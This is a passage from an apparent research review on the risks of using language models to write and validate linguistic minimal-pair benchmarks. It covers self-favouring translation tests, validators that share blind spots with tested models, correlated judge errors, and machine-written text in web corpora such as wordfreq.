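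The researchers concluded that generated tests are unreliable even for ranking models. Of the models tested, Llama 3.3 scored highest at answering a question correctly on all four versions of a human-written CondaQA passage (51.2%) but lowest on the generated versions (36.4%). However, there were only 44 generated sets of four versions. When the researchers showed Llama each passage in a separate chat instead of all four in one, its score on the human sets fell to 27.9%. Because the ranking depends so much on how the passages are presented, it is weak evidence about the effect of who wrote the questions.

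According to Gill and colleagues, generating the items cost orders of magnitude less than crowdsourcing. However, to check that the items were usable, one researcher read 421 questions and 926 alterations, and the team paid $1,744 for 1,242 human answers, or about $1.40 each.

### Tests that favour their author

A model can also have an advantage on a test it wrote itself. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested this in translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language in Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, and each translated all the texts into English. When a separate program scored the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also scored the translations, this advantage grew to 0.26 to 0.55 places, and each model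 ranked itself first.

Although the prompts asked for varied topics, lengths and styles, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, and all three models used a narrower vocabulary than human writers. Gemini sometimes got stuck in loops, and 22% of its texts contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences. Choosing more varied texts only partly reduced the bias.

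Xu and colleagues chose languages with relatively little text because all three models translate the major languages almost perfectly, so a bias could not be measured there. Test makers are also most tempted to use a model for languages with little text, because speakers are hard to recruit.

The closest evidence on grammar comes from the Romanian benchmark BLiMP-RO, where models trained on large amounts of text did better on Claude's pairs than on the linguists' pairs.

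### Smaller jobs for the model

Researchers can limit this risk by leaving fewer choices to the model. In the Dutch benchmark BLiMP-NL, each of the 84 paradigms has ten handwritten pairs and ninety written by ChatGPT. *Evaluating the Linguistic Knowledge of Dutch Large Language Models* describes a similar method for 13 phenomena. The researchers took two to ten pairs per phenomenon from the website of a Dutch reference grammar, used ChatGPT to expand each set to fifty, and revised the new pairs by hand. The original pairs remain available in both projects, so testers can check whether the generated ones are easier.

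Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, gave a language model an even smaller role in preparing test items. They studied *action nominals*, noun phrases that describe an event, such as *John's destruction of the city*. They invented 96 languages that differ in word order, case endings and similar properties, and trained small GPT-2 models on each to find out which ways of marking the participants (here, John and the city) are easiest for a model to learn.

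For the test, GPT-4o wrote only ordinary English sentences that fitted a template. A program reduced each sentence to its basic meaning, and a handwritten grammar expressed that meaning in an invented language. A rule then introduced the error. In one of these languages, a sentence about someone who likes reading a book becomes *He likes readingca bookob*, where *-ca* marks the object of *likes* and *-ob* marks the object of *reading*. The ungrammatical version replaces *readingca* with *readsca*, which has the *-s* ending of an ordinary verb.

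GPT-4o therefore influenced what the sentences were about but not which sentence in each pair was grammatical. The small models were also trained only on text in the invented language, so they had little opportunity to pick up GPT-4o's preferences. Some of the supposedly ungrammatical sentences still had a second analysis that made them grammatical. Unlike the invented language, real languages have no complete set of rules to decide the answers, so somebody has to judge the pairs.

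### Three language models as judges

To test whether a language model could do the judging, Tang and Qu, in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, needed pairs for which every individual human vote was public. At first they found two collections: the 348 BLiMP pairs each judged by about 20 crowd workers, and QFrBLiMP, for Quebec French.

Beauchemin and colleagues made QFrBLiMP from a government website that prints recommended usage in green and errors in red. They collected 25,153 example sentences from its 2,667 articles and arranged some of them in 1,761 pairs. Twelve students, all native speakers, chose the better sentence in each pair. On average, 86% of the votes went to the majority's choice. Agreement was highest, at 96%, for the verb endings *-é* and *-er*, which sound alike, and lowest, at 70%, for prepositions left without an object. Tang and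 Qu used 1,693 of these pairs.

They counted a pair as rejected if half the judges or fewer chose the sentence labelled acceptable. The judges rejected 19 English pairs (5.5%) and 112 French pairs (6.6%). A rejected pair is not necessarily faulty, since judges may speak different dialects or disagree about a borderline case.

Tang and Qu used Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna as validators, their term for models that check labels. In the forced-choice task, a validator flagged a pair if it picked the sentence labelled unacceptable. In the rating task, it scored each sentence from 1 to 5, with the two sentences of a pair in separate batches, and flagged the pair if the sentence labelled acceptable did not score higher. In addition to these six combinations of model and task, a seventh validator took the majority vote of the three models' forced choices.

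To compare the models with people, the researchers shuffled the votes on each pair 1,000 times. They treated the first one, three or five votes as a small human panel and measured panels and models alike against the remaining votes. These are the English results:

| Validator | Agreement with the human majority | Rejected pairs caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
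| Three people | 91.9% | 46% | 26% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini, forced choice | 95.3% | 9% | 36% |
| Claude, forced choice | 94.0% | 20% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna, forced choice | 93.7% | 17% | 21% |
| Majority of the three | 94.9% | 11% | 29% |
| Gemini, rating | 90.1% | 39% | 19% |
| Claude, rating | 82.7% | 52% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Luna, rating | 81.2% | 38% | 9% |

People supported the label on 329 of the 348 pairs, so a program that approved every pair would agree with them about 94.5% of the time without flagging any errors. The forced-choice models agreed 94% to 95% of the time, a higher rate than five people achieved but hardly distinguishable from that of approving everything. For instance, none of the seven validators flagged the pair *James is pleasant to flee from* and \**James is apt to flee from*, on which the human votes were evenly split.

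The 47% for one person also needs care because when people are about evenly divided, any one of them will reject the label roughly half the time. A single judge also raises many false alarms, since only 16% of the flags fall on pairs that the others reject. Using more judges doesn't catch more of these pairs, but it reduces false alarms.

The researchers therefore combined the last two columns into one score, F1, which is high only if both are high. One person scored 0.24 and three people scored 0.33. Gemini's ratings scored 0.25, the best of the models. With only 19 rejected pairs, the gap between Gemini and three people could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.30 in favour of the people to 0.15 in favour of Gemini.

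The models did relatively better in French. Using forced choice, they caught 38% to 46% of the rejected pairs, compared with 50% for one person, and their F1 scores fell between those of one person and three people. But the French votes were less consistent. The verdicts of two random halves of the judges correlated at only 0.45, below the minimum of 0.5 that Tang and Qu had set in advance for their main comparison.

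They also tried showing the validators the label and asking whether most native speakers would agree with it. This caught 28% to 40% of the rejected English pairs, but it raised so many false alarms that the best result was only about as good as one person's.

### How a shared blind spot makes a test easier

A validator that makes random mistakes discards some good items without changing the average score, but one that makes the same mistakes as the model under test biases that score.

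A hypothetical benchmark has 100 pairs, all correctly labelled. The tested model gets 72 of the 80 ordinary pairs right. In the other 20, the acceptable sentence contains a regional word that is rare in training text, and the model gets only 8 right. Its overall score is 80%. A validator then flags ten pairs, and the test maker deletes them.

| Ten pairs deleted | Correct answers remaining | Score |
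|---|---|---|
| A typical random ten | 72 of 90 | 80% |
| Ten of the pairs with regional words | 76 of 90 | 84% |
| Ten pairs that the tested model gets wrong | 80 of 90 | 89% |

In the second row, the validator has no information about the tested model, but it is biased against the same words because it learned from similar text. The tested model's score rises by four points although the model has not improved. In the third row, the extreme case, the validator and the model fail on exactly the same sentences.

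Wrong labels can add to the effect. If the validator agrees with a wrong label, the item stays in the test, and a tested model that makes the same mistake gets credit for it.

### Good pairs that the validator rejects

To see how much this happens, Tang and Qu tested ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on both sets of pairs. Before scoring any of these models, they chose Gemini's ratings as the main filter because Gemini had the highest F1 on BLiMP.

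Among pairs that people supported, the ten models averaged 18.9 points lower on those Gemini had flagged than on those it had accepted. The gap appeared in all 70 combinations of a validator and a tested model. The result mainly reflects French pairs, which made up 341 of the 364 flagged. For the 23 flagged English pairs, the gap was 15.7 points, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 28.9.

One of the French pairs describes a painter who uses oil, acrylic and watercolour well. The word for these is *matériaux* in the recommended sentence and *médiums* in the other. Eleven of the twelve students chose *matériaux*, but only two of the ten models preferred it. All seven validators flagged the pair, which tests approved vocabulary more than grammar. The students may also have been more alert to official usage than other speakers, because Beauchemin and colleagues had given them practice items and advice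 on what to watch for. Vocabulary doesn't explain the whole gap, though, which was still at least 17.5 points when Tang and Qu left out any one phenomenon.

To test whether any disagreement, human or not, marks a pair as difficult, the researchers had people do the flagging. Supported pairs flagged by one person were 13.7 points harder for the models than the rest, and those flagged by a majority of three people were 21.7 points harder. The difference for Gemini's ratings, measured in the same way, was 19.5 points, which is larger than for one person but not larger than for the majority of three. The forced-choice validators provide better evidence that models share a blind spot, because they flagged about as many pairs as three people did, and those pairs were 27 to 32 points harder.

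Deleting all the pairs Gemini flagged raised the tested models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. Human filtering also raises scores, because models do badly on the pairs people reject. The table shows the average accuracy of the ten models under each filter.

| Test | All pairs | Without pairs that people rejected | Without pairs that Gemini flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
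| BLiMP | 78.1% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| QFrBLiMP | 81.9% | 84.4% | 87.8% |

In English, Gemini's filter made the test no easier than the human filter did, but in French it made the test easier. Gemini flagged a quarter of the French pairs, though people supported four-fifths of those. The error rate of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell from 12.1% to 9.0% with the human filter and to 5.6% with Gemini's, a further 3.4 points. Gemini's filter therefore made the model appear much closer to mastering Quebec French than the speakers' judgments warrant.

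The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, with at most two of the 45 pairwise comparisons coming out differently under another filter. This kind of filtering is therefore less of a problem for ranking models than for finding out what they still get wrong.

### The Dutch replication

Tang and Qu later found a third collection with individual judgments, a part of BLiMP-NL. Before running any model on it, they fixed the prompts, the filter, the tested models and the conditions for success. People had rated each sentence in its 756 pairs separately, from 1 to 7, so Tang and Qu defined support as the chance that a random rating of the acceptable sentence was higher than a random rating of its partner. By this measure, people rejected 38 pairs.

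The main result held. Supported pairs that Gemini flagged were 13.4 points harder for the tested models (interval 5.4 to 21.1), and deleting all flagged pairs raised scores by 1.6 points more than random deletion. The comparison with people was less clear. Pairs flagged by one human rater were 8.5 points harder, and only one of the seven validators had a reliably larger gap. As in English, average scores were practically the same after Gemini's filter and the human filter.

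There is strong evidence in all three languages that validators wrongly reject pairs that are hard for other models. The evidence that this makes a benchmark easier than human checking would comes only from Quebec French, where official and general usage differ and the filter removed the most pairs. The tested models were also small. Larger models may get these pairs right, in which case deleting the pairs would change their scores less. Tang and Qu did not test why validators and tested models make errors on the same sentences. They suggest that the models were trained on similar text, with rare words as one likely source of the shared errors.

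### Adding more validators

In the English test, a majority vote of three models from several companies caught 11% of the rejected pairs, fewer than Claude or GPT-6 Luna caught alone. Combining models this way assumes that their mistakes will cancel out.

Models' mistakes also seem to overlap on other kinds of test. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even those from different companies. When one model's answers served as the answer key, weaker models' scores were inflated because mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct. Stronger models lost points on questions that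 model had got wrong.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models used as judges. That may seem low, but it greatly reduces the value of a panel. If *n* judges are equally reliable and every two of them have errors with correlation *r*, averaging their scores is as good as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

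independent judges. For ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, this is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The correlation was higher still among the most accurate models. Hossain and colleagues recommend having a small set of trusted examples, using it to find out which mistakes the judges share, and choosing the voting method on that basis.

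### Where models can still help

There are serious practical arguments for using language models to write or check test items. Having people check every pair is expensive, and BLiMP and MultiBLiMP did not attempt it. Language models can also write plausible sentences, whereas templates can produce odd ones, such as sentences about people running around glaciers. Human authors are not a perfect standard either, since surveys of speakers have overturned some of linguists' labels.

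The three sets of votes suggest that using validators to choose which items people review first would avoid most of the harm. The table shows what would happen if people reviewed only the pairs that Gemini's ratings flagged.

| Test | Pairs for people to review | Rejected pairs among them | Rejected pairs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 31 of 348 | 8 | 11 |
| QFrBLiMP | 426 of 1,693 | 85 | 27 |
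| BLiMP-NL | 69 of 756 | 19 | 19 |

In French, people would find three-quarters of the rejected pairs by reading a quarter of the benchmark, and in English and Dutch they would find about half by reading a tenth. They would also keep the difficult but valid pairs that an automatic filter deletes. Tang and Qu recommend this kind of review, preferably with several judges per pair, because single judges raise many false alarms.

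Reviewing only the flagged pairs leaves in place any bad pairs that the validator accepted, so people also need to judge some of the accepted pairs. In QFrBLiMP, people rejected 27 of the 1,267 accepted pairs, and a random sample of 200 would contain about four of those 27. That is too few to measure the rate precisely, but it would show that the validator misses some bad pairs. Without such a sample, a test maker can report only how often the validator agreed with the labels, which was high for every forced-choice model in the English test.

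For languages with few speakers to consult, the evidence favours having them check test items rather than write them. But the filter's value for these languages is uncertain, because all three sets of votes come from languages with plenty of text. A validator that performs poorly in a language might flag so many pairs that it saves no work, or accept faulty pairs along with the rest. The test maker could check for this beforehand by running the validator on a few dozen pairs that speakers have already judged, including some they rejected.

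## Corpora that contain machine-written text

A test can also contain machine-written sentences without the tester knowing. A sentence from a web page counts as attested because someone wrote it for their own purposes, and until about 2022 the tester could assume the writer was a person.

### The end of wordfreq

wordfreq is a free software library that estimates how often people use each word in more than 40 languages. Its sources, according to Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has 'polluted the data'*, include social media, Wikipedia, news, books and web text. Frequency lists of this kind help researchers choose test words that are equally common, or deliberately rare.

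In 2024 Robyn Speer, the creator of wordfreq, announced that it would no longer be updated because generative AI had "polluted the data". *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down* quotes Speer as doubting that "anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language used by humans". The web had always contained spam, but older spam was easier to recognise and leave out. The last version of wordfreq is still available.

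*Why wordfreq will not be updated* reproduces another of Speer's reasons. Collecting large amounts of text used to be unobjectionable, but people now do it mostly to train generative AI, and Speer did not want to work on anything that could benefit that industry or look like part of it. The decision was therefore partly a protest, and it is not a measure of how much of the text was affected.

### How much of the web is machine-written

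The most thorough estimate, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), is based on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, which implies that it was about 11% then, soon after Speer's announcement.

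The share varied by language, domain and incoming links. It was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. Sites on .com had almost 30%, but .edu and .gov sites had only about 6%. The share was 11.6% on the few hundred sites with the most important incoming links, which include Wikimedia's, and 27.5% on the least connected sites.

All these figures depend on software that detects machine text. Visokay and colleagues mainly used Open Pangram, which was trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. For English they added Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to language models. They checked how often the detectors wrongly flag human text by running them on snapshots from before 2022, when hardly any web text came from language models. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones, although they had set it to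 flag only 1% of human text in a benchmark. A commercial detector flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period, so Open Pangram's flags were almost certainly mistakes.

To find out how much machine text the detectors miss, the researchers used collections of known machine text. Open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of the English texts, depending on the collection, but only 36% of those in other languages. With a single detector, the correction for both kinds of error is

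true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share caught − false-alarm rate).

If a detector flags 27% of English pages and has a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, the true share of machine-written pages depends on how much machine text the detector catches. The share is 33% (0.225 / 0.68) if it catches 72.5%, 26% if it catches 90%, and 37% if it catches 66%. The researchers' own model is more elaborate, but it also relies on benchmarks that may not resemble ordinary web pages. Their estimate for other languages is the least certain, because more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the labelled collections covered.

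*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same detector but found a much lower share, 10% of English pages from July 2026. Pew Research Center, which published the study, puts the false-alarm rate at around 1%, and the researchers did not correct for machine-written text that the detector missed. Applying the formula, assuming the detector catches 72.5% of such text, would raise their figure only to about 13%, so most of the gap must have other causes. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little main text, and the two teams chose the detector's cut-off in different ways.

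Estimates are higher for new text than for the web as a whole, which still contains many old pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages from the Internet Archive as they first appeared. In their tests, the commercial detector Pangram v3 made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words, but each length range had only 20 human and 20 machine texts. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite averaged the results of three detectors on 55,400 English articles. Each detector wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed, on average, less than 2% of articles Graphite generated with three language models.

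| Study | Text | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, if dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

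The share of new articles that Graphite classifies as machine-written has stayed near 50% since early 2025. The machine-written share of all pages could still be rising, since new pages add to the old ones. Graphite did not test its detectors on drafts that a person had revised, and Axios pointed out in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) that many articles are now written partly by a person and partly by a machine.

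### The grammar of machine text

Machine text harms a corpus mainly when its grammar differs from that of human text. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences using 12,000 English texts, ranging from podcasts to academic articles. They gave six language models about 500 words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style. Then they compared each output with the human author's own continuation, counting 66 features of grammar and vocabulary. The table gives four of the results for GPT-4o, with invented examples.

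| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | *She left, slamming the door* | 5.3 times |
| *That* clause as subject | *That he lied surprised nobody* | 2.6 times |
| Nominalization (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | *development*, *robustness* | 2.1 times |
| Passive without an agent | *The castle was sold* | About half |

These habits seem to come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Versions of Llama 3 without this training used the features about as often as people do, while versions with it differed much more. Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may write differently, but other studies have found a similar style. In *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026), machine-written reports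 had more present participles and nominalizations than reports by students or experts. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) also describes a noun-heavy style that prompting changed only slightly.

Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, used a formal grammar to compare *New York Times* articles with imitations by six language models. They too found systematic differences in the texts' grammatical structures. Civico (2025), in *Linguistic statistical universals*, measured broader statistical properties. He trained versions of GPT-2 to imitate Jane Austen, Jules Verne and Giovanni Verga. These models were much better than simple word-sequence models at reproducing long-range patterns, but not at reproducing the novelists' vocabulary distributions.

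### What happens to a test corpus

If a share *m* of a corpus is machine-written, and machines use a form *r* times as often as people do, the form's frequency in the corpus is

1 + m(r − 1)

times its frequency in human text. The table applies this to the figures for GPT-4o, including its fondness for the word *tapestry*, which it used 155 times as often as people did.

| Form | 1% machine text | 10% | 24% |
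|---|---|---|---|
| *tapestry* | 2.5 | 16 | 38 |
| Present participial clause | 1.04 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| *That* clause as subject | 1.02 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Nominalization | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Passive without an agent | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Real web pages will show smaller changes, because people often use a language model only for editing and because different models overuse different words. Still, the calculation explains why a word-frequency list would be distorted first. Even 1% of machine-written text could more than double the count of an overused word while leaving grammatical frequencies almost unchanged.

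Bestvater and colleagues studied pages published after ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and 2026, the dashes that chatbots favour became about twice as frequent, and sentences built like "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4 per 10,000 words. Use of a list of words typical of AI, including *delve* but also common ones like *key*, rose from 11.9 to 26.0. But most of that increase had happened by late 2023, and the starting figure comes from the few pages that were only months old at the time, so part of the rise may reflect which pages were in the sample.

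Shifts of this size matter to tests that infer grammar from frequency. MultiBLiMP's program drops a type of agreement if subject and verb clearly agree less than 90% of the time. In a hypothetical language, people might make them agree 87% of the time because the other form is also acceptable. If 24% of the treebank came from a model that always made them agree, the rate would be 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.87, or just over 90%. The program would then keep this type of agreement and count an acceptable form as an error.

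Machine text may also make rare constructions harder to find. If language models never used a certain construction, a corpus with 24% machine text would need to be about a third larger to supply as many examples as an entirely human-written one. That increase is tolerable, but it would grow with the share of machine text. Zanotto and Aroyehun (2025) found that human texts vary more than machine texts in the features they measured, and that newer models have similar amounts of variation in their output. *Like a Human?* (Bagdasarov and Alves, 2025) found more syntactic variety in human scientific writing but more varied vocabulary in machine-written scientific texts.

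The evidence for thinning is mixed. Human texts in Zanotto and Aroyehun's study had simpler syntax on average, so machine text may contain more of some complicated constructions. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant sign that web pages were becoming more alike in style as machine text increased, though they did find growing similarity in content. However, they measured style by comparing three-character sequences, which would probably miss the loss of a rare construction.

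Informal language is more likely to disappear. A chatbot would not readily write the football supporter's phrase "However pissed off we might get", which exposed a wrong rule in the English Resource Grammar. Reinhart and colleagues found that chatbot-style models used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did.

Finally, a model may be tested on sentences written by a related model. Reinhart and colleagues trained a program to identify the author of a text from its grammar and vocabulary, and most of its errors were confusions between larger and smaller versions of the same model. A sentence written by one version is therefore likely to follow patterns to which the other assigns high probability. In a minimal pair, this could raise the score of the unaltered sentence, and errors that the models share could go unnoticed. Testers would then take a good result on "attested"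 text as evidence about human language.

### Ways to keep machine text out

The simplest remedy is to use text collected before late 2022. Many existing resources qualify. The French and Italian treebanks from which Samo and Merlo took their attested sentences, for example, go back to publications from 2014 to 2019. The relevant date is when the text was archived, since the owner of a web page can rewrite it and leave the old date in place. However, a frozen corpus contains no later changes in the language, and its sentences have been available for years, so models may have memorised them.

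Recorded conversation, like the telephone calls in Bresnan's dative study, offers new material that people produce on the spot, but it is expensive to transcribe and contains few of the constructions typical of writing. *Who Accommodates Whom?* also cites evidence that using language models changes how people speak, so recorded conversation may not be completely free of their influence.

Researchers could build new written corpora if they documented who wrote each text. Visokay and colleagues compared detectors using AITDNA, a collection of 353 English essays and scientific texts by recruited writers. AI was not involved in 95 of the texts, and the collection records what share of each of the other 258 came from a language model (typically about three-quarters). But AITDNA is tiny for a corpus, and its contributors were writing for researchers. Dolezal and colleagues suggest cryptographic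 certificates of human authorship for the web. Writers would have to use software that records their work, and someone could still retype a chatbot's answer.

Filtering a new corpus with a detector is easier but still leaves a substantial share of machine text. If 33 of 100 English pages contain machine text, a detector that catches 72.5% of them and wrongly flags 4.5% of the others would leave about 9 pages with machine text and 64 without, so 12% of the filtered corpus would still contain it. The detector's false alarms also tend to cluster on particular websites, which distorts the human part of the corpus. Restricting the corpus to government and university sites would lower the share of machine text further, but the test data would then be mostly official and academic prose.

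### Publishing a machine's draft

Some would question whether corpora need to exclude machine text. A shop owner who has a chatbot draft a web page, corrects it and publishes it is using language for a real purpose, and customers read it as they read any other page. Corpora have always included the work of ghostwriters, translators and copy editors. Dolezal and colleagues point out that language models can help non-native speakers and people with limited literacy take part in public discussion. Excluding their pages would make a corpus less representative of what people now publish and read.

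This argument is good if the corpus is meant to represent the language that readers encounter, but weaker if it is meant to show what speakers know, because approving a sentence differs from composing one. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that even when language models were asked for only minimal edits to an essay, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. When people revised essays themselves, the frequency of each part of speech usually changed by less than 5%. A writer who publishes the model's version has therefore approved many grammatical choices that they did not make.

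A writer's approval of an edited draft is some evidence that its sentences are acceptable, much like a judgment in a survey, though a hurried reader can miss an error like *the key to the cabinets are*. It is poor evidence of how often the writer would choose a participial clause or a passive. A linguist could therefore use the draft, with some caution, to check whether English allows a construction, but one studying frequencies, as Bresnan did, would need to know who chose the words.
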